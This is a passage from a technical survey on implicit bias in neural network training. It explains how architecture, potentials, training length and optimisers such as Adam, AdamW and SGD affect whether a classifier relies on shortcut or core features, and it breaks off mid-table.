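In a linear classifier, the KKT conditions identify the maximum-margin solution because the problem is convex. In a deep network, the scores depend on products of weights from different layers, so the problem is not convex and can have many KKT points. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that the limit of gradient flow may not even be a local optimum of the margin problem. For two-layer ReLU networks, it constructs a training set on which this happens with positive probability when the starting weights are random.

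A single idle neuron can be the cause. Suppose the inputs (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25) both have the label +1, and the network has two neurons. One starts out pointing downwards, so it outputs zero for both inputs, receives no gradient and never changes. The other responds to both inputs and has to raise both scores by itself, and its direction approaches (0, 1). In that direction, a weight vector of length 1 responds to each input with only 0.25, so the neuron needs a strength of 4 to give both inputs a score of 1. Two neurons that each point at one of the inputs would need a strength of only 0.97 each, or 1.94 in total. Shifting even a small part of the output to the idle neuron would reduce the total, but gradient flow cannot start that change.

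Stronger guarantees hold in some cases. Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear step, reach the global optimum at any depth. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum, though not necessarily the global one, if every neuron's input in the limit is non-zero on every training example. Neurons with negative inputs meet this condition even though they output zero. Even this local guarantee fails for networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks, which use the same weights at different positions in the image.

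If several KKT points exist on the same data, they can correspond to classifiers that use different features. Knowing the potential is then not enough to predict which feature the network will use, because the starting weights also matter.

### How the architecture supplies a potential

The norm in these theorems applies to the parameters, and the same norm on the parameters can correspond to different norms on the classifier. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose weights are products, w = uv, with gradient flow on u and v. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to w. The chain rule gives

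du/dt = −vg and dv/dt = −ug

The difference of the squares, δ = u² − v², stays constant, because its rate of change is −2uvg + 2uvg = 0. The product changes at the rate

dw/dt = −(u² + v²)g

Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², the factor u² + v² equals √(δ² + 4w²). The equation for w then no longer contains u or v separately:

dw/dt = −√(δ² + 4w²) g

In mirror flow, the factor in front of g is 1 divided by the curvature of the potential. The potential here therefore has curvature 1/√(δ² + 4w²), and integrating once gives the converted weight ½ arcsinh(2w/|δ|). Apart from the factor ½, which only changes the speed, the potential is the hyperbolic entropy with λ = δ²/4. So gradient flow on the two factors is mirror flow on their product.

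The derivation requires u and v to start at different sizes. If δ = 0, a product that starts at zero stays there. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) use such products as a simplified model of attention, the part of a language model that multiplies "query" and "key" matrices.

Changing the architecture can change which feature the classifier relies on, even when the optimiser stays the same. In the example with 16 core coordinates, gradient flow on w gives a core share of 0.5, but gradient flow on the factors u and v approaches the l1 maximum-margin classifier, which uses only the shortcut.

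Jacobs and Montúfar use the same equivalence to derive their l1 result for deep networks. They replace each weight with a product of two factors, u and v, and apply the theorem of Lyu and Li to the factors. If both factors of a weight are zero in the limit, they satisfy the KKT conditions of the problem in u and v regardless of the data. The KKT conditions of the l1 problem are stricter because they limit how useful an unused weight may be. Their proof does not show why the limit must satisfy these stricter conditions.

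Other linear networks lead to other norms. Vardi and colleagues summarise the results for networks that reach the smallest l2 norm of their parameters:

- A fully connected linear network minimises the l2 norm of the resulting classifier, whatever its depth.
- A diagonal network with D layers, in which each weight is a product of D factors, minimises the l2/D norm.
- A convolutional linear network with D layers, and filters as wide as the input, minimises the l2/D norm of the classifier's Fourier coefficients. These describe its weights as a sum of waves, so the network favours classifiers that use few frequencies.

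In the diagonal case, each weight w is a product of D factors. The sum of their squares is smallest when the factors all have the same size, and it then equals D|w|^(2/D). At D = 2 this leads to the l1 norm. For deeper networks the exponent 2/D is below 1, so the l2/D "norm" is not a true norm, and minimising it is not a convex problem.

### Diagonal networks with more than two layers

For deeper diagonal networks, gradient flow on the factors is still mirror flow on the weights. The horizon function of the corresponding potentials is the l1 norm at every depth above two, but Pesme and colleagues point out that the classifier approaches a KKT point of the l2/D problem instead. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) show in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that this point can differ from the l1 maximum-margin classifier.

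A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose there are two cows on grass, with shape and background values (1, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.2), and two camels that are their mirror images. The table compares three classifiers that give every animal a score of at least 1:

| Weights | l1 norm | Sum of \|w\|^(2/3), for D = 3 | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.83, 0.21) | 1.04 | 1.24 | all correct |
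| (1.11, 0) | 1.11 | 1.07 | all correct |
| (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.16 | all wrong |

The classifier (0.83, 0.21) has the smallest l1 norm, so a two-layer diagonal network converges to its direction. For three layers, it is not a KKT point. The other two classifiers, which use one feature each, are local optima, because putting a small weight ε on the unused feature adds ε^(2/3) to the sum of |w_i|^(2/3) and reduces the other term only by an amount proportional to ε.

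The classifier that gradient flow approaches depends on the starting weights. Let each weight be the product of three equal positive factors, w = u³. In the time variable τ from the linear derivation, 1/u falls at a rate equal to the weighted average of that feature over the examples. If all the factors start at 0.01, 1/u starts at 100 for both features. The scores are tiny at first, so both cows have about the same influence, and 1/u falls at a rate of 0.95 for shape and 1 for background. The background factors become infinite at about τ = 100, when 1/u for shape is still close to 5. The shape weight remains finite, so in the limit the classifier uses only the background.

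If the shape factors instead start at 0.011, their 1/u starts at about 91 and reaches zero first, so the classifier ends up using only the shape. With the same data, architecture and optimiser, a 10% change in some of the starting weights decides whether the network passes the reversed test. When all the factors start equal, gradient flow also ends at the worse of the two local optima.

The linear theorem fails here because τ stops increasing at a finite value, so the influence of the starting point never fades. With only two factors, u grows exponentially in τ, so it stays finite at every finite τ.

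The optimiser and the architecture also interact. If D equal factors grow together, their product w grows at a rate proportional to w^(2−2/D) under gradient flow and w^(1−1/D) under sign descent. With three layers the exponents are 4/3 and 2/3, and only an exponent above 1 makes a weight infinite in finite time. The l∞ norm also differs from the l2 norm here, because minimising the largest factor is equivalent to minimising the largest product. Depth therefore doesn't change the norm on the classifier under sign descent, but Jacobs and colleagues find that it still changes the path of training.

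### Networks that are not homogeneous

Many practical networks are not homogeneous because they have bias terms, smooth units such as GELU in place of ReLU, or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin of a convolutional network with biases also rose during training on handwritten digits, but they left the proof as an open question.

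*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the margin result for networks that are nearly homogeneous of degree M, meaning that their deviation from homogeneity grows more slowly than the M-th power of the weights' length. Training must first reach a loss that is small relative to this deviation, which is a stronger requirement than making no training errors. The l2 margin then increases almost steadily under gradient flow, and the direction of the weights converges. If the output also depends smoothly enough on the weights, the limiting direction is that of a KKT point of a margin problem. These results extend to gradient descent with finite steps under additional conditions.

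That margin problem is for a simplified network, which keeps only the part of the output that grows fastest with the weights. For example, in w·x + a ReLU(w·x), multiplying all the weights by r multiplies the first term by r and the second by r², so the simplified network keeps a ReLU(w·x) and drops the residual connection w·x. The problem that describes the limit can therefore leave out a part of the network that matters at ordinary weight sizes.

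The result covers VGG networks and, if they have no batch normalisation, ResNets (image networks with residual connections). It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. This excludes softmax attention and therefore standard transformers, the networks behind most language models. The result also applies only to gradient descent and the l2 norm. The theorems of Tsilivis and colleagues on steepest descent and of Jacobs and Montúfar on mirror flow still require exact homogeneity.

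## Does training last long enough for the limit to matter?

Training usually stops long before the classifier's direction reaches the limit the theorems describe. Whether this affects reliance on shortcuts depends on when the core share crosses one half, which can happen early, late or never.

### How slowly the direction converges

Soudry and colleagues proved that, under gradient descent, w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t). The remainder ρ(t) almost always stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) differs from its limit by about 1/log t. Halving this difference requires squaring the number of steps. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

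Gradient flow on the four photographs illustrates this. With the exponential loss, and once the influence of the starting point has faded, the weights are

w(t) = (3/7, 2/7) log t + (1.26, 0.57)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time t | Training loss | Core share for the cow on grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.443 |
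| 1 trillion | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.436 |
| limit | 0 | 0.429 |

The slow part of the path has no effect on the reversed test here, because the core share is below one half in every row. From zero, the first step goes in the direction of the sum of the examples, (4, 1). The core share is then two thirds, and the classifier labels the cow on grass correctly even with its background reversed. It loses this ability long before the slow part, when the training loss has fallen from 4 to 0.15. In this example, gradient descent learns the core feature first, and stopping early would have kept the better classifier.

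The rate stays logarithmic under common changes to the algorithm. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves this rate for random batches with a fixed step size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) analyses a loss whose tail shrinks faster than e^(−u) and finds the same rate with a better constant. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky show that the rate for constant steps cannot be improved in general. They prove a faster rate for steps that grow exponentially as the loss shrinks, but note that practitioners rarely use such steps.

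### One limit, two classifiers

Potentials with the same horizon function lead to the same limit, but they can produce very different classifiers at any loss that a real training run reaches. Take the earlier example in which every input is its label times the vector z, with 16 core entries of 1/4 and one shortcut entry of 1. Under the hyperbolic entropy, mirror flow from zero gives the weights

wⱼ = √λ sinh(τzⱼ)

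where τ is the accumulated gradient. The 16 core coordinates together contribute 4√λ sinh(τ/4) to the score, and the shortcut contributes √λ sinh(τ). The factor √λ cancels in the core share:

core share = 4 sinh(τ/4) / (4 sinh(τ/4) + sinh τ)

The score depends on λ, so a smaller λ requires a larger τ to reach the same loss. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the core contributes 1.01 to the score and the shortcut contributes 1.18, for a total of 2.19 and an exponential loss of e^(−2.19) = 0.112 per example. With λ = 0.0001, the same loss requires τ = 6.04, and the core then contributes 0.086 and the shortcut 2.10.

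| λ | Core share at a loss of 0.112 | Loss at which the core share reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 10⁻²⁵⁰ |
| 1 | 0.46 | 10⁻²⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

All four rows have the same limit, the l1 maximum-margin classifier, which gives the core no weight. With λ = 100, nobody would ever see this limit. Late in training, halving the core share requires a score about 2.5 times as high, which means a loss with about 2.5 times as many zeros after the decimal point.

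If the shortcut entry is 0.9 instead of 1, this difference changes the result on the reversed test. At a loss of 0.112, the core share is 0.52 for λ = 1 and 0.05 for λ = 0.0001. The first classifier labels every reversed example correctly and the second mislabels all of them, although their potentials have the same horizon function. The classifier with λ = 1 starts to fail once the loss drops below 0.066, while the one with λ = 100 keeps passing until the loss is about 10⁻¹².

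The cosh entropy's core share tends to 0.8 in the original example, but it is 0.54 at a loss of 0.112. The core shares of two potentials with opposite limits therefore differ by 0.08 at this loss, while those of two potentials with the same limit, λ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, differ by 0.42.

### How long is long enough?

Jacobs and Montúfar estimate the training time after which the limiting norm becomes a fair description. For the hyperbolic entropy, the quantity that governs the margin during training is Σ √(θⱼ² + λ), and the limiting problem replaces it with Σ |θⱼ|. With n weights the two differ by at most n√λ. In a homogeneous network of degree M, the first quantity grows like (log t)^(1/M), so it outgrows this difference once t exceeds roughly

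exp((n√λ)^M)

For the potential (1/p)‖θ‖ₚ^p + (λ/2)‖θ‖₂², the corresponding time is exp((pλn/2)^(M/p)).

These times are exponential in a power of the number of weights. The proof shows that they are long enough for the two quantities to agree up to a constant factor, but not that training needs that long. Even when the quantities agree to this degree, the direction may not be close to its limit. In the example with 17 weights and λ = 1, the first formula gives e¹⁷, or about 24 million, and the core share at that time is still 0.20, while its limit is 0.

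Based on the lemma, Jacobs and Montúfar advise shrinking λ as the network grows, for instance to 1/n² for the hyperbolic entropy and 1/(pn) for the other family. Their experiments support this advice. In a small two-layer network with p = 3, a larger λ kept the learned weights closer to those of gradient descent. In VGG-16, the l10 potential changed the distribution of the first layer's weights only when λ was small. With a large λ, the distribution resembled that of gradient descent, even though the limiting norm was still l10.

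In some networks the size of the starting weights sets λ. Moroshko and colleagues study diagonal networks in which each weight of the classifier is a difference of two squares, u² − v², and all the factors start at α. Gradient flow on the factors is then mirror flow with the hyperbolic entropy and λ = 4α⁴. They trained such networks on three points with three features each. When α was large, the classifier first approached the l2 maximum-margin direction and only later moved towards the l1 one. With α = 100, it did not visibly leave the l2 direction until the loss fell to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even with α = 1, it did not get close to the l1 direction until the loss fell to about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

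More layers and smaller starting weights made the l1 direction easier to reach, but when the weights are very small, gradient flow takes a long time to move away from zero. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that at ordinary starting sizes and losses, neither the l2 limit nor the l1 limit describes the classifier well, even in problems this small.

### A network that learns the shortcut first

A network that has to construct its features takes longer to learn some than others. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow this step by step in the two-layer network described earlier, where the shortcut is easier to compute than the core.

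Each input in their model consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction m of the examples, called the minority. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random. The neurons have the form a·ReLU(w·x), and SGD trains both layers from small random weights with the logistic loss.

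The first phase is very short. While the network's output is close to zero, all examples have nearly the same influence, so each neuron's weight on the shortcut, w₃, moves at a rate proportional to a(1/2 − m), where a is the neuron's output weight. This pushes w₃ towards the same sign as a. After about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the step size, w₃ and a have the same sign in every neuron.

From then on a and w₃ reinforce each other, and w₃ grows exponentially. The neuron's weights on the core also grow exponentially, but from a much smaller value. The core affects the slope of the loss only through examples where the random inputs nearly cancel and the first two numbers therefore decide whether the neuron is active. The initial push towards the core is thus smaller by a factor of about √d. After roughly log log d/η further steps, the network predicts with the shortcut alone.

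The last phase takes up most of the training. Ordinary examples now have a score of about γ, and minority examples about −γ. With ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), the shortcut weight changes at each step by about

η w₃ (1 − m − ψ(γ))

The bracket is the difference between two pushes. Ordinary examples make up a fraction 1 − m and push the weight up with strength 1 − ψ(γ), which shrinks as their scores rise. Minority examples make up a fraction m and push it down with strength ψ(γ). If m is much smaller than 1/log d, the upward push remains larger throughout the period studied. Meanwhile, the core weights grow at a rate that shrinks like e^(−γ), so the shortcut increasingly suppresses them.

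LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log d/η steps, the network classifies the majority correctly and the minority incorrectly, except for at most a fraction d^(−C) of each group, for some constant C. The network has not yet separated the data, because it still mislabels almost every minority example in each new batch. The margin theorems for deep networks apply only after separation, so they neither contradict nor explain this result.

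### When the minority is larger

If m stays fixed as d grows, the two pushes eventually balance. The shortcut weight stops growing when

γ = log((1 − m)/m)

which is 2.2 for a minority of 10%. The minority examples still have a high loss at this point, and the network can reduce it by learning the core. In a simplified model of one neuron, the core weights then grow exponentially at the rate 2m(1 − m) log((1 − m)/m). From a core weight of 0.001, they overtake the shortcut after a training time of 18 for a minority of 10%, 84 for 1% and 571 for 0.1%.

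Simulations of a full network with d = 100 and ten neurons behaved similarly. The network again learned the shortcut first. When the minority was large enough, several neurons learned the core feature at around step 500, and the network came to classify both the majority and the minority correctly. Other neurons kept using the shortcut, but it did not determine the final predictions. There is not yet a proof for the full network.

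This analysis covers only SGD. A potential could change the order of learning, because it determines how quickly small weights move. Under the hyperbolic entropy, a weight w moves at a speed of √(w² + λ) times the slope of the loss. If λ is small compared with w², the speed is proportional to the weight, so a feature with a steeper slope pulls ahead exponentially. If λ is large, the weights move almost as they do under gradient descent.

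### Simplicity bias

Earlier experiments had suggested that networks strongly prefer simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one of their datasets, a single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. Along each of the other 49 coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so a boundary needs four pieces. Each of the 50 coordinates predicts the label perfectly on its own.

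Shuffling the values of some coordinates among the examples showed which coordinates a trained network used. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others at once changed neither the predictions nor the distribution of the scores. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates, and with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The networks did not use the photographs, although one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

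The networks still relied on the simple coordinate when it allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%. They scored 94–95% on new data but 98.4–99.9% on the training data, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions without learning a complex feature, presumably by memorising them.

Shah and colleagues see a conflict between their results and margin maximisation, since a classifier that combined all the coordinates would keep the examples much further from its boundary. For a simple case, they prove that a one-hidden-layer network learns the linear feature and leaves the weight on a three-band feature close to its starting value. The proof covers a constant number of steps with the hinge loss, so it describes early learning and not the limit for the logistic loss.

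The experiments don't refute the margin theorems either. The distance from an example to the boundary is a margin in input space, whereas the theorems for deep networks concern the score divided by a power of the norm of all the weights. A boundary with several pieces may need larger weights, in which case the classifier could rely on the simple feature in the limit too. Shah and colleagues found the same preference with several optimisers, but they had randomly rotated the synthetic data. This spreads every feature over all the coordinates and removes the differences in spread that could let a potential favour one feature over another.

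In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this preference is that learning the first feature leaves little gradient for learning the others. The slope of the logistic loss on an example with score u has size 1/(1 + e^u), which is 0.5 at u = 0 and 0.007 at u = 5. Once one feature has raised the scores, the examples hardly push the weights towards any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a model where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones.

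In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The network learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Training for longer did not help, and neither did Adam, weight decay or dropout.

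The theorem on gradient starvation, however, describes the end of training, not the order in which features are learned. It shows that in a linearised network with weight decay, strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to a weaker feature coupled to it. With weight decay, this problem has a single optimum, which gradient descent reaches whichever feature it learns first. As the weight decay shrinks to zero, the direction of the optimum approaches the l2 maximum-margin classifier, an earlier result that Soudry and colleagues cite. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that the limit determines which features the classifier relies on.

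In a second experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, a network learned the shortcut without depending on it. The task was to sort handwritten digits into two groups, and a colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, gave 68.4%. On blank images that contained only the colour, both networks had 9.4% accuracy, about what following the colour would give, so both had learned it. Spectral decoupling had kept enough of the gradient for the network to learn the digits' shapes as well. The researchers tuned every method on the test set, so one should expect a smaller gain in practice.

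### The limit or the first feature?

The order in which a linear classifier learns features can determine the classifier we have when training stops, but not the limit, because gradient descent approaches the same direction from every starting point. On the four photographs, the classifier learned the core feature first but relies on the shortcut in the limit, so a prediction from the order alone would also have been wrong after a fairly short time.

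In deep networks the two views can both be right, because the feature that grows first can determine which KKT point the network approaches, as in the three-layer diagonal network. The potential's shape then affects the result both near the starting weights and far from them. For runs of ordinary length, the evidence suggests that the shape near the starting weights matters more. The effect of λ on VGG-16 is some evidence for this, although Jacobs and Montúfar measured the sizes of the weights there, not the features.

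An experiment could distinguish between the two views by teaching one network the core before the shortcut appears in the data, and another the shortcut before the core. Both would then train on the same full dataset to the same very low loss. Their core shares should converge as the loss falls if reliance depends on the limit, but stay apart if it depends on which feature was learned first. The networks would have to be compared at equal values of log(1/loss), because an ordinary run may end before a logarithmic drift becomes visible. Jacobs and Montúfar trained small student networks to a loss below 10⁻⁵⁰, which shows that such runs are feasible.

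A second experiment would compare two pairs of potentials. The first pair, the hyperbolic entropy with two different values of λ, gives the same limiting norm but different early learning. The second pair, the hyperbolic entropy with λ = 1 and the cosh entropy, gives similar early learning but different limiting norms. If results on the reversed test differed mainly within the first pair, the horizon function would be a poor guide to the features a trained network uses. If they differed mainly within the second pair, the limit would matter even for training of ordinary length.

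## Does Adam rely on shortcuts less than SGD?

In small experiments, Adam relies less than SGD on shortcuts that occupy only a few coordinates. With strong weight decay, Adam can rely on them more than SGD does. AdamW, the version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, relies more than SGD on the same shortcut when that shortcut covers many coordinates. On two standard photo benchmarks, the difference between Adam and SGD is smaller than the variation between runs.

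### How Adam updates the weights

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope g and a running average v of the squared slope:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t to correct for the low start. It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

The usual values are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and, for the stability constant, ε = 10⁻⁸.

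At the first step the corrected averages are g and g², so every weight moves up or down by almost exactly η, however steep its slope, as in sign descent. Later steps stay close to sign descent as long as the slopes change slowly. When a slope keeps switching between +1 and −1, m stays near zero while √v stays near 1, so the weight hardly moves.

Sign descent approaches the l∞ maximum-margin classifier, as mirror flow with the cosh entropy does. In the example with 16 core coordinates and one shortcut coordinate, its core share is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for gradient descent. With one core coordinate and 16 shortcut coordinates, its core share is 0.2. If Adam behaves like sign descent, it should rely less than SGD on a concentrated shortcut and more on a spread-out one.

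### When Adam reaches the l∞ margin

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that the l∞ margin of a linear classifier trained with Adam approaches the largest possible value. They assume that every step uses the whole training set, ε = 0, β₁ ≤ β₂, and the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit.

Adam also approaches the largest margin faster than gradient descent, because its steps do not shrink as the gradients do. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the remaining gap after t steps is at most of order t^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps, whereas gradient descent has to square the number of steps to halve its own. Adam loses this advantage if the step size falls like 1/t, because its bound then shrinks only like 1/log t.

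Leaving out ε matters because Adam with a fixed positive ε eventually behaves like gradient descent and approaches the l2 margin. *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) extends this to deep networks for Adam without momentum (β₁ = 0), where the limiting directions are KKT points of the l2 margin problem.

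Both theorems are correct, so the question is which one describes a real run. Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom train until the slopes are as small as ε, and in their simulations the l∞ theory also described Adam with ε included. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* supports them by calculating how long each phase lasts. By the time the slopes have fallen to ε, the weights have grown to a length of order log(1/ε). To change their direction, training must move them a comparable distance in steps that are now tiny. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order (log 1/ε)², but getting a fixed part of the way to the l2 classifier takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε.

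The paper tested this on eight random datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, when Adam's updates had come within about 6% of pure gradient steps, the classifier's l2 margin had closed only 17% of the gap between the l∞ solution's l2 margin and the largest possible l2 margin.

In the example with 16 core coordinates, suppose each weight moves in proportion to −g/(|g| + ε), which is Adam without its running averages, and ε is 10⁻⁸. The core share is 0.80 at an exponential loss of 10⁻⁴, 0.78 at 10⁻⁸, 0.65 at 10⁻¹⁶ and 0.53 at 10⁻⁸⁰, and it approaches 0.5 as the loss falls further. For a linear classifier trained on the whole dataset at each step, the l∞ margin is therefore the better guide at any loss that matters in practice.

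### One example at a time

Almost nobody trains large networks on the whole dataset at each step. For gradient descent this makes no difference to the limit, but for Adam it can. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analysed a version that takes the examples one by one in a fixed order, with ε = 0. If β₂ is close to 1, the change in each weight over one pass through the data is approximately proportional to

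−Σ gᵢ / √(Σ gᵢ²)

where gᵢ is the slope from example i alone. With the whole dataset in each step, the denominator would be |Σ gᵢ|, and the ratio would be plus or minus 1.

If all coordinates have the same absolute value within each example, Adam's denominator is the same for every weight, so Adam run on one example at a time behaves like a form of gradient descent. Baek and colleagues prove that it then converges to the l2 maximum-margin classifier, provided the loss goes to zero and the step size shrinks suitably. They confirmed this on the four examples (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), where full-batch Adam went to the l∞ maximum-margin classifier instead. On ten random points with 50 features, the one-by-one version ended up at neither classifier. In general, its limit maximises the margin in a norm that depends on the data.

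The formula also implies that small batches make Adam's first steps sensitive to how reliable a feature is, though still not to its size. Suppose a core coordinate, multiplied by the label, has the same value in every example, and a shortcut coordinate has the wrong sign in a fraction m of the examples. All examples have equal influence at the start of training, so the ratio for the shortcut is 1 − 2m times the ratio for the core, or 0.8 times if these minority examples make up 10% of the data. Full-batch Adam would move both weights equally.

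This dependence on the batch is specific to Adam's denominator. Signum, which takes the sign of the running average m and has no v, converges to the l∞ classifier for any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1.

### AdamW and its box

There are two ways to combine weight decay with Adam. Adam with an l2 penalty adds λw to each slope before computing the averages, so it rescales the decay along with the slope. AdamW instead subtracts ηλw directly from each weight.

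For the first version, a resting point must satisfy ∇L(w) + λw = 0. Gradient descent with the same penalty has the same resting points. The condition for AdamW is different, and sign descent with decay shows why. Its update can be written as

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−sign(g)/λ)

So each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards a corner of the box in which no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. A weight whose slope keeps the same sign ends up at the wall of the box, and a weight can settle inside the box only if its slope is zero.

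Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove the corresponding result for AdamW itself. If its weights converge, they converge to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss inside this box. If the loss is convex, no point in the box has a lower loss. The theorem again assumes full batches, ε = 0 and β₁ ≤ β₂, but it does not require separable data. Xie and Li also give a counterexample with β₁ > β₂ in which AdamW converges elsewhere.

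The box has its corners on the diagonals, like the l∞ unit ball, so AdamW should also favour spread-out features. But this effect depends on the size of λ. PyTorch, a widely used software library, sets λ to 0.01 by default, which gives a box of radius 100. The decay needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to take effect, or 100,000 steps at a step size of 0.001, so the box has no influence in a short run.

### A bent boundary and a small rotation

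The results so far mostly concern linear classifiers, but in *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent and sign descent in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Their data have two informative coordinates. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The best boundary bends around the left cluster, but a vertical line also separates the classes fairly well.

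With gradient flow, every neuron provably turns towards the horizontal axis and the boundary becomes the vertical line. The total push on a neuron always points closer to the horizontal than the neuron does, even when the neuron starts slightly above the axis and the upper cluster pushes it upwards. Sign descent uses only the signs of the gradient's two components, so it moves each neuron equally far in both directions. Neurons with a positive output weight therefore end up on one of the two diagonals, and the network predicts the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|, which has a bent boundary.

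The theorem assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that falls linearly as the score rises. With 5,000 examples and an ordinary loss, Adam also learned a bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 points higher than gradient descent's. The data contain no shortcut, since both coordinates stay informative after training.

Vasudeva and colleagues note that in a separable version of the task, the straight and the bent classifier are each KKT points of both the l2 and the l∞ margin problem. Margins therefore do not explain the difference, and which classifier a network reaches depends on the path of training.

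The answer also depends on the coordinates. The rotation experiment by DePavia and colleagues, described earlier, used the same kind of data, and their theorem explains why Adam's boundary straightens. After a rotation by an angle γ, the direction that best separates the classes is (cos γ, sin γ). If the clusters are far enough apart, its positive second component outweighs the push from the upper or lower cluster. Both slopes then have the same sign in every neuron, so sign descent moves all neurons along (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The network learns the boundary x₁ = −x₂ whatever the angle.

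The theorem requires more widely separated clusters for smaller angles. In the experiment, a rotation of 5.6 degrees was enough even though the clusters did not meet the theorem's conditions. Adam's boundary was then about 39 degrees away from gradient descent's. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the two methods learned the same line.

The researchers used new coordinates to restore the bent boundary. They also prove that, in these coordinates, the result of any deterministic gradient-based method does not depend on how the data are rotated. Restoring the boundary also required ε = 3, hundreds of millions of times the usual value. With that ε and the ordinary coordinates, Adam's boundary was nearly straight even on unrotated data.

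### Tests with shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues then compared Adam with SGD on tasks that do contain shortcuts. In the simplest, a network with one hidden layer separates images of the digit 0 from those of 1 and 2. A 2 × 2 pixel patch in the corner is red for one class and green for the other. They trained a network with each optimiser until the loss reached 0.005. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and the one trained with Adam was 86% accurate. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

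Ortega repeated this test and got 66.2% for SGD and 90.2% for Adam, with a standard deviation of less than two points over five runs. The result is reproducible, and it fits the l∞ theory, because the patch occupies few coordinates while a digit occupies many.

A harder task joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit is the shortcut and agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. A ResNet-18 was right on 0.8% of its worst group of test images after training with SGD and 14.2% after training with Adam, so both networks still followed the digit almost always. The difference was clearer in the features they had learned. Retraining only the last layer on data without the correlation raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images, both networks failed completely on the worst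 group before this retraining.

Another test used inputs of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature was a complicated function of eight of them, and the shortcut was a single number that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers tried several learning rates for each optimiser and compared the networks at a similar training loss, which makes this one of their fairer comparisons. They then retrained the last layer to predict the core function, and the correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. Both networks learned the shortcut early, but the SGD network retained it, while the Adam network largely lost it as it learned the core. The gap was smaller with PyTorch's default starting weights, where the correlation was 0.75 for SGD and 0.84 for Adam.

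The remaining four tests use standard benchmarks. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments came up earlier. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is that contradictions often contain words such as "not". The table gives the accuracy on the worst group and its standard deviation over four runs:

| Benchmark | SGD | Adam | Difference |
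|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 | 1.5 |
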